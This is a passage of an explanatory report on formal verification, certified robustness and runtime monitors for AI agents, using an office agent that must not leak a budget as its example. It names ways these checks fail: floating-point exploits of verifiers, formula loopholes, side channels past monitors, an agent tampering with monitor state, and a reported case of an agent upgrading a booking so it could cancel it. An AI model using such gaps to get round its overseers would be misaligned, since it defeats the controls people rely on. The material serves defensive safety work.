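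Real networks rarely contain such extreme sums, but a small rounding error matters when two scores are almost equal. Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* and found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims about a trained network. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. A verifier can avoid this by making its bounds wide enough to include every possible rounding error, but it then proves fewer claims.

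The competition has had the same problem. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to violate the specification's limits slightly, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output missed the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but still dependent on the software.

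For the office, this means a proof about the classifier on the developer's computer may not hold exactly on the company's server. Compressing the weights to save memory would create a different network, which would need its own proof.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals, so it works with networks of any size. It creates a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this new classifier keeps its label for every change to the input smaller than

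$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label under noise, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance is Euclidean, so many small changes can add up to a large one. With two labels, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

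The proof considers the worst possible original classifier that is consistent with $p_A$. This turns out to be one that divides the inputs along a flat boundary, directly across the attacker's path. If the attacker moves the input by a distance $d$, the probability of the original label falls at most to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $d < R$. The result is also tight, since the label probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

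Suppose the office adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to the budget's embedding 300 times, and the network classifies every noisy copy as "confidential". By the same calculation as for 300 clean tasks, $p_A$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16. If the network classified 3,000 noisy copies the same way, the radius would be about 1.55, so using ten times as many copies increases it by only a third.

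This sampling relies on safer assumptions than tests of the whole agent do, because the company generates the noise itself. It can make the samples independent and doesn't have to assume that future files will resemble past ones. If the bound on $p_A$ is right, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes chosen by an attacker. But the confidence applies to each certificate separately. If the office certifies 1,000 files at 95% confidence, on average up to about 50 of the radii could be too large.

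Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the classifier has to recognise noisy inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unmodified images. For a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a classifier that was right on 44%. A radius of 1 allows a complete change to one pixel, or a change of 8 steps out of 255 to each of 1,000 pixels.

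### Robust labels and correct labels

The sentence classifiers in the competition closely resemble the office's. Each takes 30 numbers from an embedding model and has 128 hidden neurons. One deals with questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other with medical queries. Their developers altered characters and words in each sentence, or had a language model rephrase it, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting embeddings. The claim to be proved was that every point in the box receives the same label.

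α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes, even though the developers had trained the networks to resist attacks within them. This may exaggerate the danger, because a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs have the opposite limitation. If an attacker thinks of a rewording whose embedding lies outside the box, the proof doesn't cover it. The embedding model is also outside the proof, so nothing guarantees that two sentences with the same meaning will have similar embeddings.

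A robustness certificate guarantees that nearby inputs receive the same label, but not that the label is right. If the office classifier wrongly labels the budget as ordinary, a certificate with a large radius means that the classifier will also mislabel slightly different versions. A program that labels every file as ordinary is robust at any radius and would let every confidential file through.

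Nearby inputs sometimes need different labels. Two versions of a price list might differ by one word, "draft" or "published", and only the draft is secret. A certificate that the network gives both versions the same label would guarantee a mistake on one of them. A certificate also remains valid under concept drift, when the correct label for an input changes, so it can end up guaranteeing a wrong label.

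Certified accuracy, which Cohen and colleagues report, partly addresses this by counting only inputs whose label is both robust and correct. Measuring it requires knowing the correct labels, so the office could measure it on old files that staff have already checked but not on the file the agent is about to send. Even a correct label protects the file only if the agent acts on it, and the agent could read the "confidential" label and still attach the budget.

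### Transformers and language models

Most language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks in ACAS Xu. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains one reason. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention multiplies and divides uncertain values by each other, which makes tight bounds harder to find. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard tools must hold all of a network's matrices on one processor. They adapted methods that developers already use to split the training of large models among several processors.

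Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that their method, which computes tighter bounds, verified many cases that earlier methods could not, and that its advantage in tightness grew with the depth of the network. But the vision transformers in the 2026 competition had only two or three layers, and the winner still left 77 of the 200 claims unsettled.

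Results on actual language models cover much less of the system. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes proofs about GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The proofs cover how the first two layers distribute attention when any of five sample inputs is changed slightly. They may help researchers check explanations of how the model works, but they don't guarantee anything about what it will write.

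Extending such results to the whole model is difficult because small errors can grow from layer to layer. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler extracted version and bounds the total difference by

$$\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the error in block $i$ and $L_j$ is the most that a later block can magnify a difference. If each of 32 blocks could double it, an error in the first block could grow by a factor of about two billion. The paper relies on measured errors and assumptions about the $L_j$, and explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

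### Why "harmless" is not a specification

Even with a much faster verifier, the office could not prove that its language model is harmless, because a proof needs precise definitions of $X$ and $Y$.

The first difficulty is that the model could receive any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. The problem becomes manageable only if the set of inputs has a compact description, such as a fixed pattern. A company could describe a form with three fields this way, but not everything a vendor might write in a PDF.

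The safe outputs are even harder to define. "We can go up to $240,000" is harmless in an email to the finance director but damaging in one to the vendor. The number alone is harmless to a reader who doesn't know what it refers to. Whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they already know, so a mathematical definition of $Y$ would have to include these facts, which are not part of the text.

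The company could use a second model to define harm and try to prove that this model approves everything the first one writes. Such a proof would rule out only the harms that the second model detects, so a hint about the price would count as safe if the second model missed it.

A specification can be narrow, for example that the model never writes the exact string "240,000". But this permits "240k" and "just under a quarter of a million". It is also probably false for most models as they normally run, because a language model usually chooses each token at random from a distribution that gives every token a nonzero probability. No string is then impossible unless other software removes it. Rules for tool calls are easier to write, because a tool call has named fields, such as a recipient and an attachment, that ordinary software can check.

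## Proving properties of an agent's plans and tool calls

A company can prove that the ordinary software around its language model follows a rule without analysing the model itself. The proof allows the model to choose any tool, with any arguments, at any time, so it holds however the developers trained the model and even if a hidden line in a vendor's PDF misleads it. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called AgentVerify that treats the model this way, as a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning a source of choices about which the proof assumes nothing.

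A proof about an agent's behavior has to cover either the software that decides whether a tool call runs or a plan that the model has already written. It can't show that the model itself will behave well, because the model could take any action, including emailing a company's budget immediately. For either kind of proof, the company needs a precise rule about the order of events.

### One rule in temporal logic

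Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and the office needs only two of them. $G\,\varphi$ ("globally") means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on. $\varphi \; W \; \psi$ ("weak until") means that $\varphi$ holds at every step until one where $\psi$ holds, or at every remaining step if $\psi$ never does. The rule that after a confidential read there is no external send until redaction becomes

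$$G\,(\text{read} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{send} \; W \; \text{redact}))$$

"Read" is true at a step where the agent reads a file labelled confidential, "send" where it emails an outside address, and "redact" where it runs the redaction tool. The arrow means "if, then" and $\neg$ means "not". If the rule used ordinary "until", written $U$, instead of $W$, it would also require the redaction to happen eventually. An agent that read the budget and then stopped work would then break the rule, even though it had sent nothing outside the company.

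Software checks a plan by going through it one step at a time and tracking whether a ban on sending is in force.

| Step | Read, summarise, send | Read, redact, send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read: the ban begins | Read: the ban begins |
| 2 | Summarise: the ban continues | Redact: the ban ends |
| 3 | Send: breaks the rule | Send: allowed |

The same bookkeeping can be used to prove that the rule holds in every possible run. Suppose the software refuses to send anything outside while the ban is on. The agent can take five actions: read a confidential file, read an ordinary one, redact, summarise or send. Each can happen with the ban on or off, which makes ten cases. A confidential read turns the ban on, a redaction turns it off, and the other three actions leave it unchanged. None of the ten cases breaks the rule, and each leaves the ban correctly on or off for the next step. By induction, no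 sequence of tool calls the model makes can break the rule, however long it is.

The proof is correct, but the rule has holes. If the agent reads the budget and a contract, redacts only the contract and then sends an email, the ban ends too early. A separate ban for each file $f$ fixes this:

$$\forall f: \; G\,(\text{read}(f) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{send} \; W \; \text{redact}(f)))$$

Even this version allows the agent to read the budget, summarise it, redact the original and then send the earlier summary, which still contains the price. To stop that, the rule has to track where the email's text came from as well as the order of the steps.

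### Soteria's verified plans

The ban can stop the email, but it doesn't help the agent give the vendor what it needs. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to do both by having the agent write a plan, proving that the plan follows the rules, and then checking each tool call as the agent carries out the plan.

A language model first drafts the specifications from the company's policy and the tool descriptions, and people correct the drafts. Each tool gets a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Other rules cover whole sequences of calls. For example, before an airline agent cancels a reservation, it must have checked that the customer has not already flown any part of it. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. The office could use a rule like the refund one for its summaries,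 because that kind of rule tracks where data came from.

For each request, the agent's model writes a plan as a short program with branches. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it within the past 24 hours. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then examines every path through the plan. It keeps a log of the calls on each path, their order, and which results went into each variable. The log for the path that cancels the reservation contains no check for flights already taken, so Dafny rejects the plan. The model receives the error and can try again up to eight times.

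Dafny also checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract and that the plan can't reach a branch where no option applies. The proof covers every result the tools could return under their contracts, so it depends on those contracts being accurate. The system also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier step, because its method needs a finite path to the end.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a runtime monitor checks each proposed call against the same rules and blocks violations. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to finish. If no plan passes every check, the system uses the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor for the rest.

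Checking a plan has an advantage over checking single calls when a rule requires a later step. For example, a rule in one of the benchmarks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't determine whether the agent will read it back, but a verifier can confirm that every path through the plan includes the later read.

### Results on 207 tasks

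He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from the customer service benchmark $\tau^2$-bench, and on 43 tasks with files, documents and terminals from the Toolathlon benchmark. They compared it with four baselines. One had no guardrail beyond the written policy in the model's instructions. The other three were NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call, AgentSpec, which blocks calls that break fixed rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions while the agent runs.

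The table shows the safe success rate, the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The first number in each cell is the best of the four baselines' rates, and the second is Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
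| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these tests, while every baseline broke some. But the monitor enforced the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, so a score of 100% shows that the monitor worked, but not whether the formulas match the airline's policy.

The success rates are more informative, although the proofs don't seem to explain most of the improvement. He and colleagues tested the system on the airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. Verifying the plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44% to 46% and left Gemini's at 32%. Adding a library of ready-made plans for standard procedures raised the rates to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Verification alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini, presumably because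 the agents could ignore their verified plans.

A plan can also make the agent more decisive. In the retail tasks that required a change such as an exchange, Opus without a guardrail made the expected tool call only 57% of the time. It often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a person. When a plan specified the call, Opus made it every time.

Two results suggest caution about the size of the gains. The main tests ran each task once. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three repairs per plan instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, if tasks finished with violations are included, two of the four models finished fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guardrail, with Opus falling from 30.2% to 18.6%. Many of the violations on Toolathlon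 were failures to look at a file before or after writing it, and some companies might accept those in exchange for more finished work.

With Opus, planning raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the system wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. It lowered the cost of a Toolathlon task, which needs only one plan, from $0.97 to $0.43.

Companies that fix an agent's workflow in advance can check it once instead of at every request. In their review, Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of the 18 such workflows checked with a tool called AgentProof failed a rule requiring human approval. The tool can check a workflow of 5,000 steps in under a second. Plans that a model writes as it goes are harder to check. The verified systems in the review handle 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies demonstrates model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible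 states, on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

### When the formula is wrong

Writing the specifications for Soteria took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. That is quick, but the customer service policies already existed as documents written for agents to follow, and the people who checked the formulas had to know logic. He and colleagues still found wrong and missing formulas while auditing their results, and corrected them.

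Soteria may still leave at least one loophole. The airline allows customers to cancel business class reservations. In one test, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a customer to business class so that it could cancel the booking, which He and colleagues call an unintended workaround. Soteria's monitor would have blocked that cancellation until the agent checked whether any flights had already been taken. But the formula for cancellations requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent that upgraded the customer and looked up the reservation again would apparently satisfy it.

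A wrong formula can look very reasonable. Suppose the office's policy says "don't send anything outside until you have redacted it", and a language model translates this as

$$\neg\,\text{send} \; W \; \text{redact}$$

This is valid LTL, and it gives the right answer for both plans in the earlier table. However, it imposes a single ban, which the first redaction lifts permanently. An agent that redacts the floor plan, then reads the budget and sends it unredacted would pass.

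Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of translation the field's bottleneck. Their main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests translation from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for planning problems. Given no examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A verifier would have accepted nearly all of GPT-4o's translations but solved the wrong problem in most cases.

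These percentages are a poor guide to what a company should expect now, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and describing a planning problem is a different task from writing a safety rule. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "Very Low", the lowest of four grades, which means further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. They give the same rating to seven of the nine main claims in their review. For LTL, they have moderate confidence that models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

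One person chose the review's 38 studies from 71 search results in May 2026. When three authors screened the results of a repeated search in September, they mostly agreed on which papers qualified, but they found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed.

The safest response for the office is probably to test each formula on short plans whose verdicts people already know, including strange ones, such as a plan that redacts the wrong file first. He and his colleagues also checked each policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule they could enforce had a formula.

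### Labels and redactions as premises

Even if the office gets its formula exactly right, the proof covers only correctly labelled files, because "read" is true only when the agent reads a file *labelled* confidential. If the classifier has mislabelled the budget as ordinary, "read" is false when the agent opens it. The ban never begins, so the agent can send the budget while the rule holds at every step.

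The rule "no file labelled confidential leaves without redaction" guarantees that no confidential file leaves without redaction only if every confidential file is labelled correctly. The temporal logic can't prove that the labels are correct, and neither can a robustness certificate for the classifier, since a classifier can be robust and still assign the wrong label. The company could instead give the monitor the classifier's estimated probability that a file is confidential, but then the guarantee would no longer be absolute.

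The proof could also rest on a premise that is easier to defend. If the agent is banned from sending any file without redaction unless it is in a folder that staff have cleared, the proof depends on staff putting the right files in that folder instead of on the classifier. The drawback is that the agent can send much less without redaction.

The redaction tool raises the same problem. Its contract might specify that its output contains no confidential text, and Dafny would treat that as a fact in the proof. Soteria also checks contracts while the agent runs and stops the task if a result violates one. This works when ordinary code can test the result, such as by confirming that a cancelled reservation has the status "cancelled", but there is no such simple test for whether a document still reveals a price.

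### The evidence in Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

Some systems use the word "proof" for something quite different from a mathematical proof. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which each important action comes with a certificate. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a technique developed in the 1990s in which a program comes with a mathematical proof of its safety that the recipient's computer can check.

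The certificate records the agent's proposed action, who requested it, which policy applied, who approved it and where the data went. Its "proof bundle" contains a readable summary, the evidence, the check results and a digital fingerprint of the contents. If an auditor later replays the decision, the software recalculates the risk result, compares it with the stored one, and reports any missing evidence, changed policy or mismatched fingerprint. Blocked actions also get a bundle, which shows that the action did not run.

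None of this proves mathematically that the action was safe. If the classifier labels the budget as ordinary and the agent emails it, the certificate can be complete and authentic but contain the wrong label. The bundle would still help investigators after the leak.

Wang's tests also show that keeping reliable records is separate from making safe decisions. The system made the right decision, such as allowing the action or asking for approval, in all 96 test cases, while a set of fixed rules got 58.3% right. When Wang removed the part that protects the records, every decision was still right, but none of the fingerprints remained stable. The perfect score is weak evidence because the 96 cases came from 24 templates, and Wang, who works for Ond Holdings, did not publish the cases or the system's thresholds.

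### From tool calls to the world

The office cares about what the vendor learns, but a rule about tool calls covers only part of that. Proofs about outcomes require a description of the world outside the software.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first published in 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out a research programme for formally verifying AI systems. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and all three are hard to write for AI. A trained network is difficult to model, especially if it keeps learning, nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic, and engineers don't know how to specify what counts as a pedestrian. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry add two challenges: building faster tools for training, testing and verification, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

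Their advice is to write specifications for the behaviour of the whole system rather than for the learned component. For example, a self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from every object, and engineers can state this requirement without defining "pedestrian". The advice works well for cars because distance is a physical quantity. It helps less in the office, where the requirement "The vendor learns nothing confidential" describes the whole system but still depends on the word "confidential", which is also undefined in the classifier's task.

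They also suggest, more usefully here, that engineers identify the assumptions a proof needs and choose ones the system can monitor as it runs. The office's software could check that the classifier is working and that it labelled each file after its latest edit, and stop sending emails if either check fails. It could not check the accuracy of the labels in the same way.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend this kind of programme to AI systems that could be far more capable than today's. They argue that tests can't give enough confidence in such systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Their alternative has three components:

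- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which people can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

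Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, Level 0 has no model, Level 1 is a simulator that nobody can inspect, Level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from none at Level 0 to a complete account of everything people might want at Level 7.

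The office's temporal rule is roughly a Level 3 specification, a handwritten formula for a limited property. At Level 4, the formula can use neural networks to define difficult terms. The office could then write a rule about "confidential" text and use its classifier to identify that text, but the guarantee would depend on the classifier's labels, even when they are wrong.

### Objections to modelling the world

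Andrew Dickson argues in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that formal verification cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to a real system only as far as the symbols describe that system accurately. He thinks that for the most important dangers, such as harm to human bodies, people can't build a detailed enough model or measure the starting conditions it would need.

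The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, two of the best-known supporters of provable safety, are co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper contains several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model.

One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

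$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This avoids overstating the claim, but small error probabilities add up over many steps, just as small leak rates do. At 0.1% per step, the lower bound on the probability of finishing without an error falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone also has to justify the 0.1%, and Dickson doubts that anyone can know such a number.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems only partly convincing. Such an AI needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might try. Its understanding might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

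Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, Seshia and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. The office's proof about the ban treats the language model the same way. Seshia and colleagues warn, however, that a set that is too broad can produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If the office models its employees as able to do anything, that includes emailing the budget to the vendor themselves, which no restriction on the agent can prevent.

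Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed a more ambitious approach, in which the world model would be provably derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation required to be a major obstacle. They also acknowledge that perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation. They thereby concede much of Dickson's point about starting conditions.

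Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees will be strong enough for the systems that worry them most. The prospects are better for narrower systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already build adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers.

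### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that verification must fail even with unlimited computing power. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a string of symbols contains. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it.

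Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is about any verifier that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. For every sufficiently large $n$, such a verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Suppose it could do so for $n$ = 1,000,000 bits. Somebody could then write a program that lists the verifier's proofs until it finds one of this form, and prints the $x$ in it. The program might be 10,000 bits long, plus about 20 bits to write down the number one million. It would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

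The argument is sound, but it doesn't use anything about the policy. The obstacle is the second half of the statement, $K(x) > n$. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove such claims when $n$ is above some limit, and adding "and the output complies" doesn't make them easier to prove. The theorem rules out proving that a particular output both complies with the policy and has a complexity above a large $n$, but a company only needs to prove that the output complies.

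Hasan concludes much more broadly that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. This doesn't follow, and the office's rule is a counterexample. A record of a million tool calls with random file names has very high complexity, but a program can still go through it once, track when the ban is on, and confirm that no email was sent during a ban. Those steps, written out, are a proof of $P(x)$. The proof is long, but one exists for every finite record that follows the rule, however complex.

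As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which a verifier then checks. This has a related problem, because if a compliant output really had no proof that the verifier could accept, there would be nothing to attach. The proposal may still be practical, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Some safety properties have no complete verifier, a limit that follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Suppose the office agent writes a program for the company's server, and the program must never email anyone outside the company, however long it runs. No verifier that is always right can confirm every program that obeys this rule. The company can still enforce the rule by running only the programs its verifier confirms, but it will sometimes refuse a harmless one.

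## Runtime monitors that enforce fixed rules

The proof about the office agent's ban on outside emails assumed that some software would refuse to send them. A runtime monitor can do this. Each time the agent's model proposes a tool call, the monitor intercepts it and checks it against the monitor's rules and its record of the run so far. If the rules allow the call, the monitor passes it on and updates its record. Otherwise, it blocks the call, and the agent either gets an error message or has to stop.

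Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a monitor that checks every access in this way. An older example is the part of an operating system that controls access to files.

### An automaton for the redaction rule

The monitor's record can be very small. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) specifies rules as automata, which are machines that move between states as events arrive. One example bans a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, and a read moves it to a "file read" state that has no transition for sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

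That automaton has no way back, so a single read would end the office agent's correspondence for good. The office's rule lifts the ban after redaction and keeps a separate ban for each file. The monitor's state can therefore be the set $B$ of confidential files that the agent has read but not yet redacted. The set starts empty and changes as follows:

- Reading a confidential file $f$ adds $f$ to $B$.
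- Redacting $f$ removes it from $B$.
- The monitor allows an outside email only if $B$ is empty.
- Every other call leaves $B$ unchanged.

Here is one run.

| Step | Proposed call | Decision | $B$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the floor plan (ordinary) | Allow | Empty |
| 2 | Read the budget (confidential) | Allow | Budget |
| 3 | Read a contract (confidential) | Allow | Budget, contract |
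| 4 | Redact the contract | Allow | Budget |
| 5 | Email the vendor | Block | Budget |
| 6 | Redact the budget | Allow | Empty |
| 7 | Email the vendor | Allow | Empty |

Step 5 is the email that a single ban for all files would have let through.

The monitor should add the budget to $B$ before the budget's text reaches the agent, and remove it only after the redaction tool reports success. If the monitor removed the budget as soon as it allowed step 6, a crash in the redaction tool would leave the agent free to send the original. $B$ also has to last as long as the agent's memory. If the agent keeps notes overnight but the monitor starts each morning with an empty set, the agent could send the vendor a price it wrote down the day before.

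### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor of this kind. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. If $\Gamma$ is the set of acceptable runs, it is a safety property when every run $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \;\, \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

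Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. The formula means that every unacceptable run has a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable. For the redaction rule, that point is when the agent sends an unredacted file, so the monitor has to stop the run just before then.

"The vendor eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite delay violates it, because the agent could still reply at the next step. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the reply never comes. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the goods, but the seller can still do nothing.

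Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. A monitor that can also act on the agent's behalf could send the vendor a standard holding reply, for example ten minutes before a two-hour deadline.

A monitor also cannot enforce the office's real aim, that the vendor learns nothing confidential, but the reason is different. Detecting a leak requires comparing the actual run with runs that never happened, and the monitor observes only the actual run. Suppose the agent writes that the company would prefer the cheaper shelving. This reveals something about the budget only if the agent would have written something else with a larger budget. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent such leaks actually enforce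 a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a read. A stricter rule also stops harmless runs, and a rule that forbids everything prevents every leak but leaves the agent unable to do any work.

### What the guarantee covers

If the office's monitor works as designed, no run it controls will break the redaction rule, however badly the agent's model behaves. This guarantee depends on three conditions.

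The monitor must see every relevant event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. The office agent might be able to put the price in a calendar invitation, in a comment that triggers a notification email, or in a web search. The monitor must also be able to prevent the call, which it can't do if it only receives a copy of the log afterwards. Finally, the agent must not be able to change the monitor. Otherwise, an agent with permission to edit files on the same server could empty $B$.

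Even then, the guarantee depends, like the proof, on the formula, the file labels and the redaction tool being correct. It also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its work, because an agent that keeps trying to send the same forbidden email forever is still fully compliant.

### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a way to keep a physical machine safe after a monitor rejects a command. The machine normally runs on a sophisticated but untrusted controller. A second controller, simple enough to verify, takes over when the first is about to make the machine unsafe.

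The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor accepts a command from the untrusted controller only if the machine will still be in $R$ at the next check, whatever happens in between. Otherwise, it switches to the simple controller, so a machine that starts in $R$ never leaves it.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor must switch to the brakes when a fixed obstacle is 2.2 metres away. A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 1 metre away would brake too late. The proof covers the brakes, the distance sensor and the switch, and it needs no assumptions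 about the learned controller.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Engineers compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield has to look ahead. Suppose a learner controls a valve that fills a 100-litre tank at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 94 litres.

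Both methods need a model of what the machine can do next, and such models exist for brakes and water tanks. They also assume that a safe action exists whenever the monitor needs one.

### A safe fallback for an office agent

Doing nothing works well as an office agent's fallback for a single email, because a blocked email can't leak a file. It works less well in the middle of a task. For example, an agent moving the warehouse contract to a new vendor might cancel the old vendor's delivery before the monitor blocks the email that orders the new one. The company would then have no delivery, which may do more harm than the leak would have. Similar problems arise if the agent is blocked after withdrawing one team's access to a folder but before giving it to another, or after sending the first of two emails that only make sense together.

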